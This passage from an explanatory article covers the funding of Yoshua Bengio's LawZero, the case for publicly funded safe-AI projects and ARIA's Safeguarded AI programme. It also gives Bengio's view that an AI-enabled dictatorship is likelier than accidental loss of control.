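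By April 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million. Bengio hoped that government support would bring the total to hundreds of millions, but training a system to match the leading models would cost billions. Dung and Mai think publicly funded projects are better placed than private companies to accept a high safety tax, because losing customers matters less to them. Britain has spent public money on a related idea through ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, though it now concentrates on tools for verified software and hardware.

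Bengio does not think a better architecture would be enough. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he calls for companies and governments to stop developing ever more capable systems. He told Wiblin that he now thinks a dictatorship built on AI is even more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a way to prevent the accident. He wants a group of countries to agree to develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and never use it to dominate others. An honest predictor would make such an agreement more useful by giving its members something safer to build, but the predictor could also help a dictator accurately forecast where opposition would appear.
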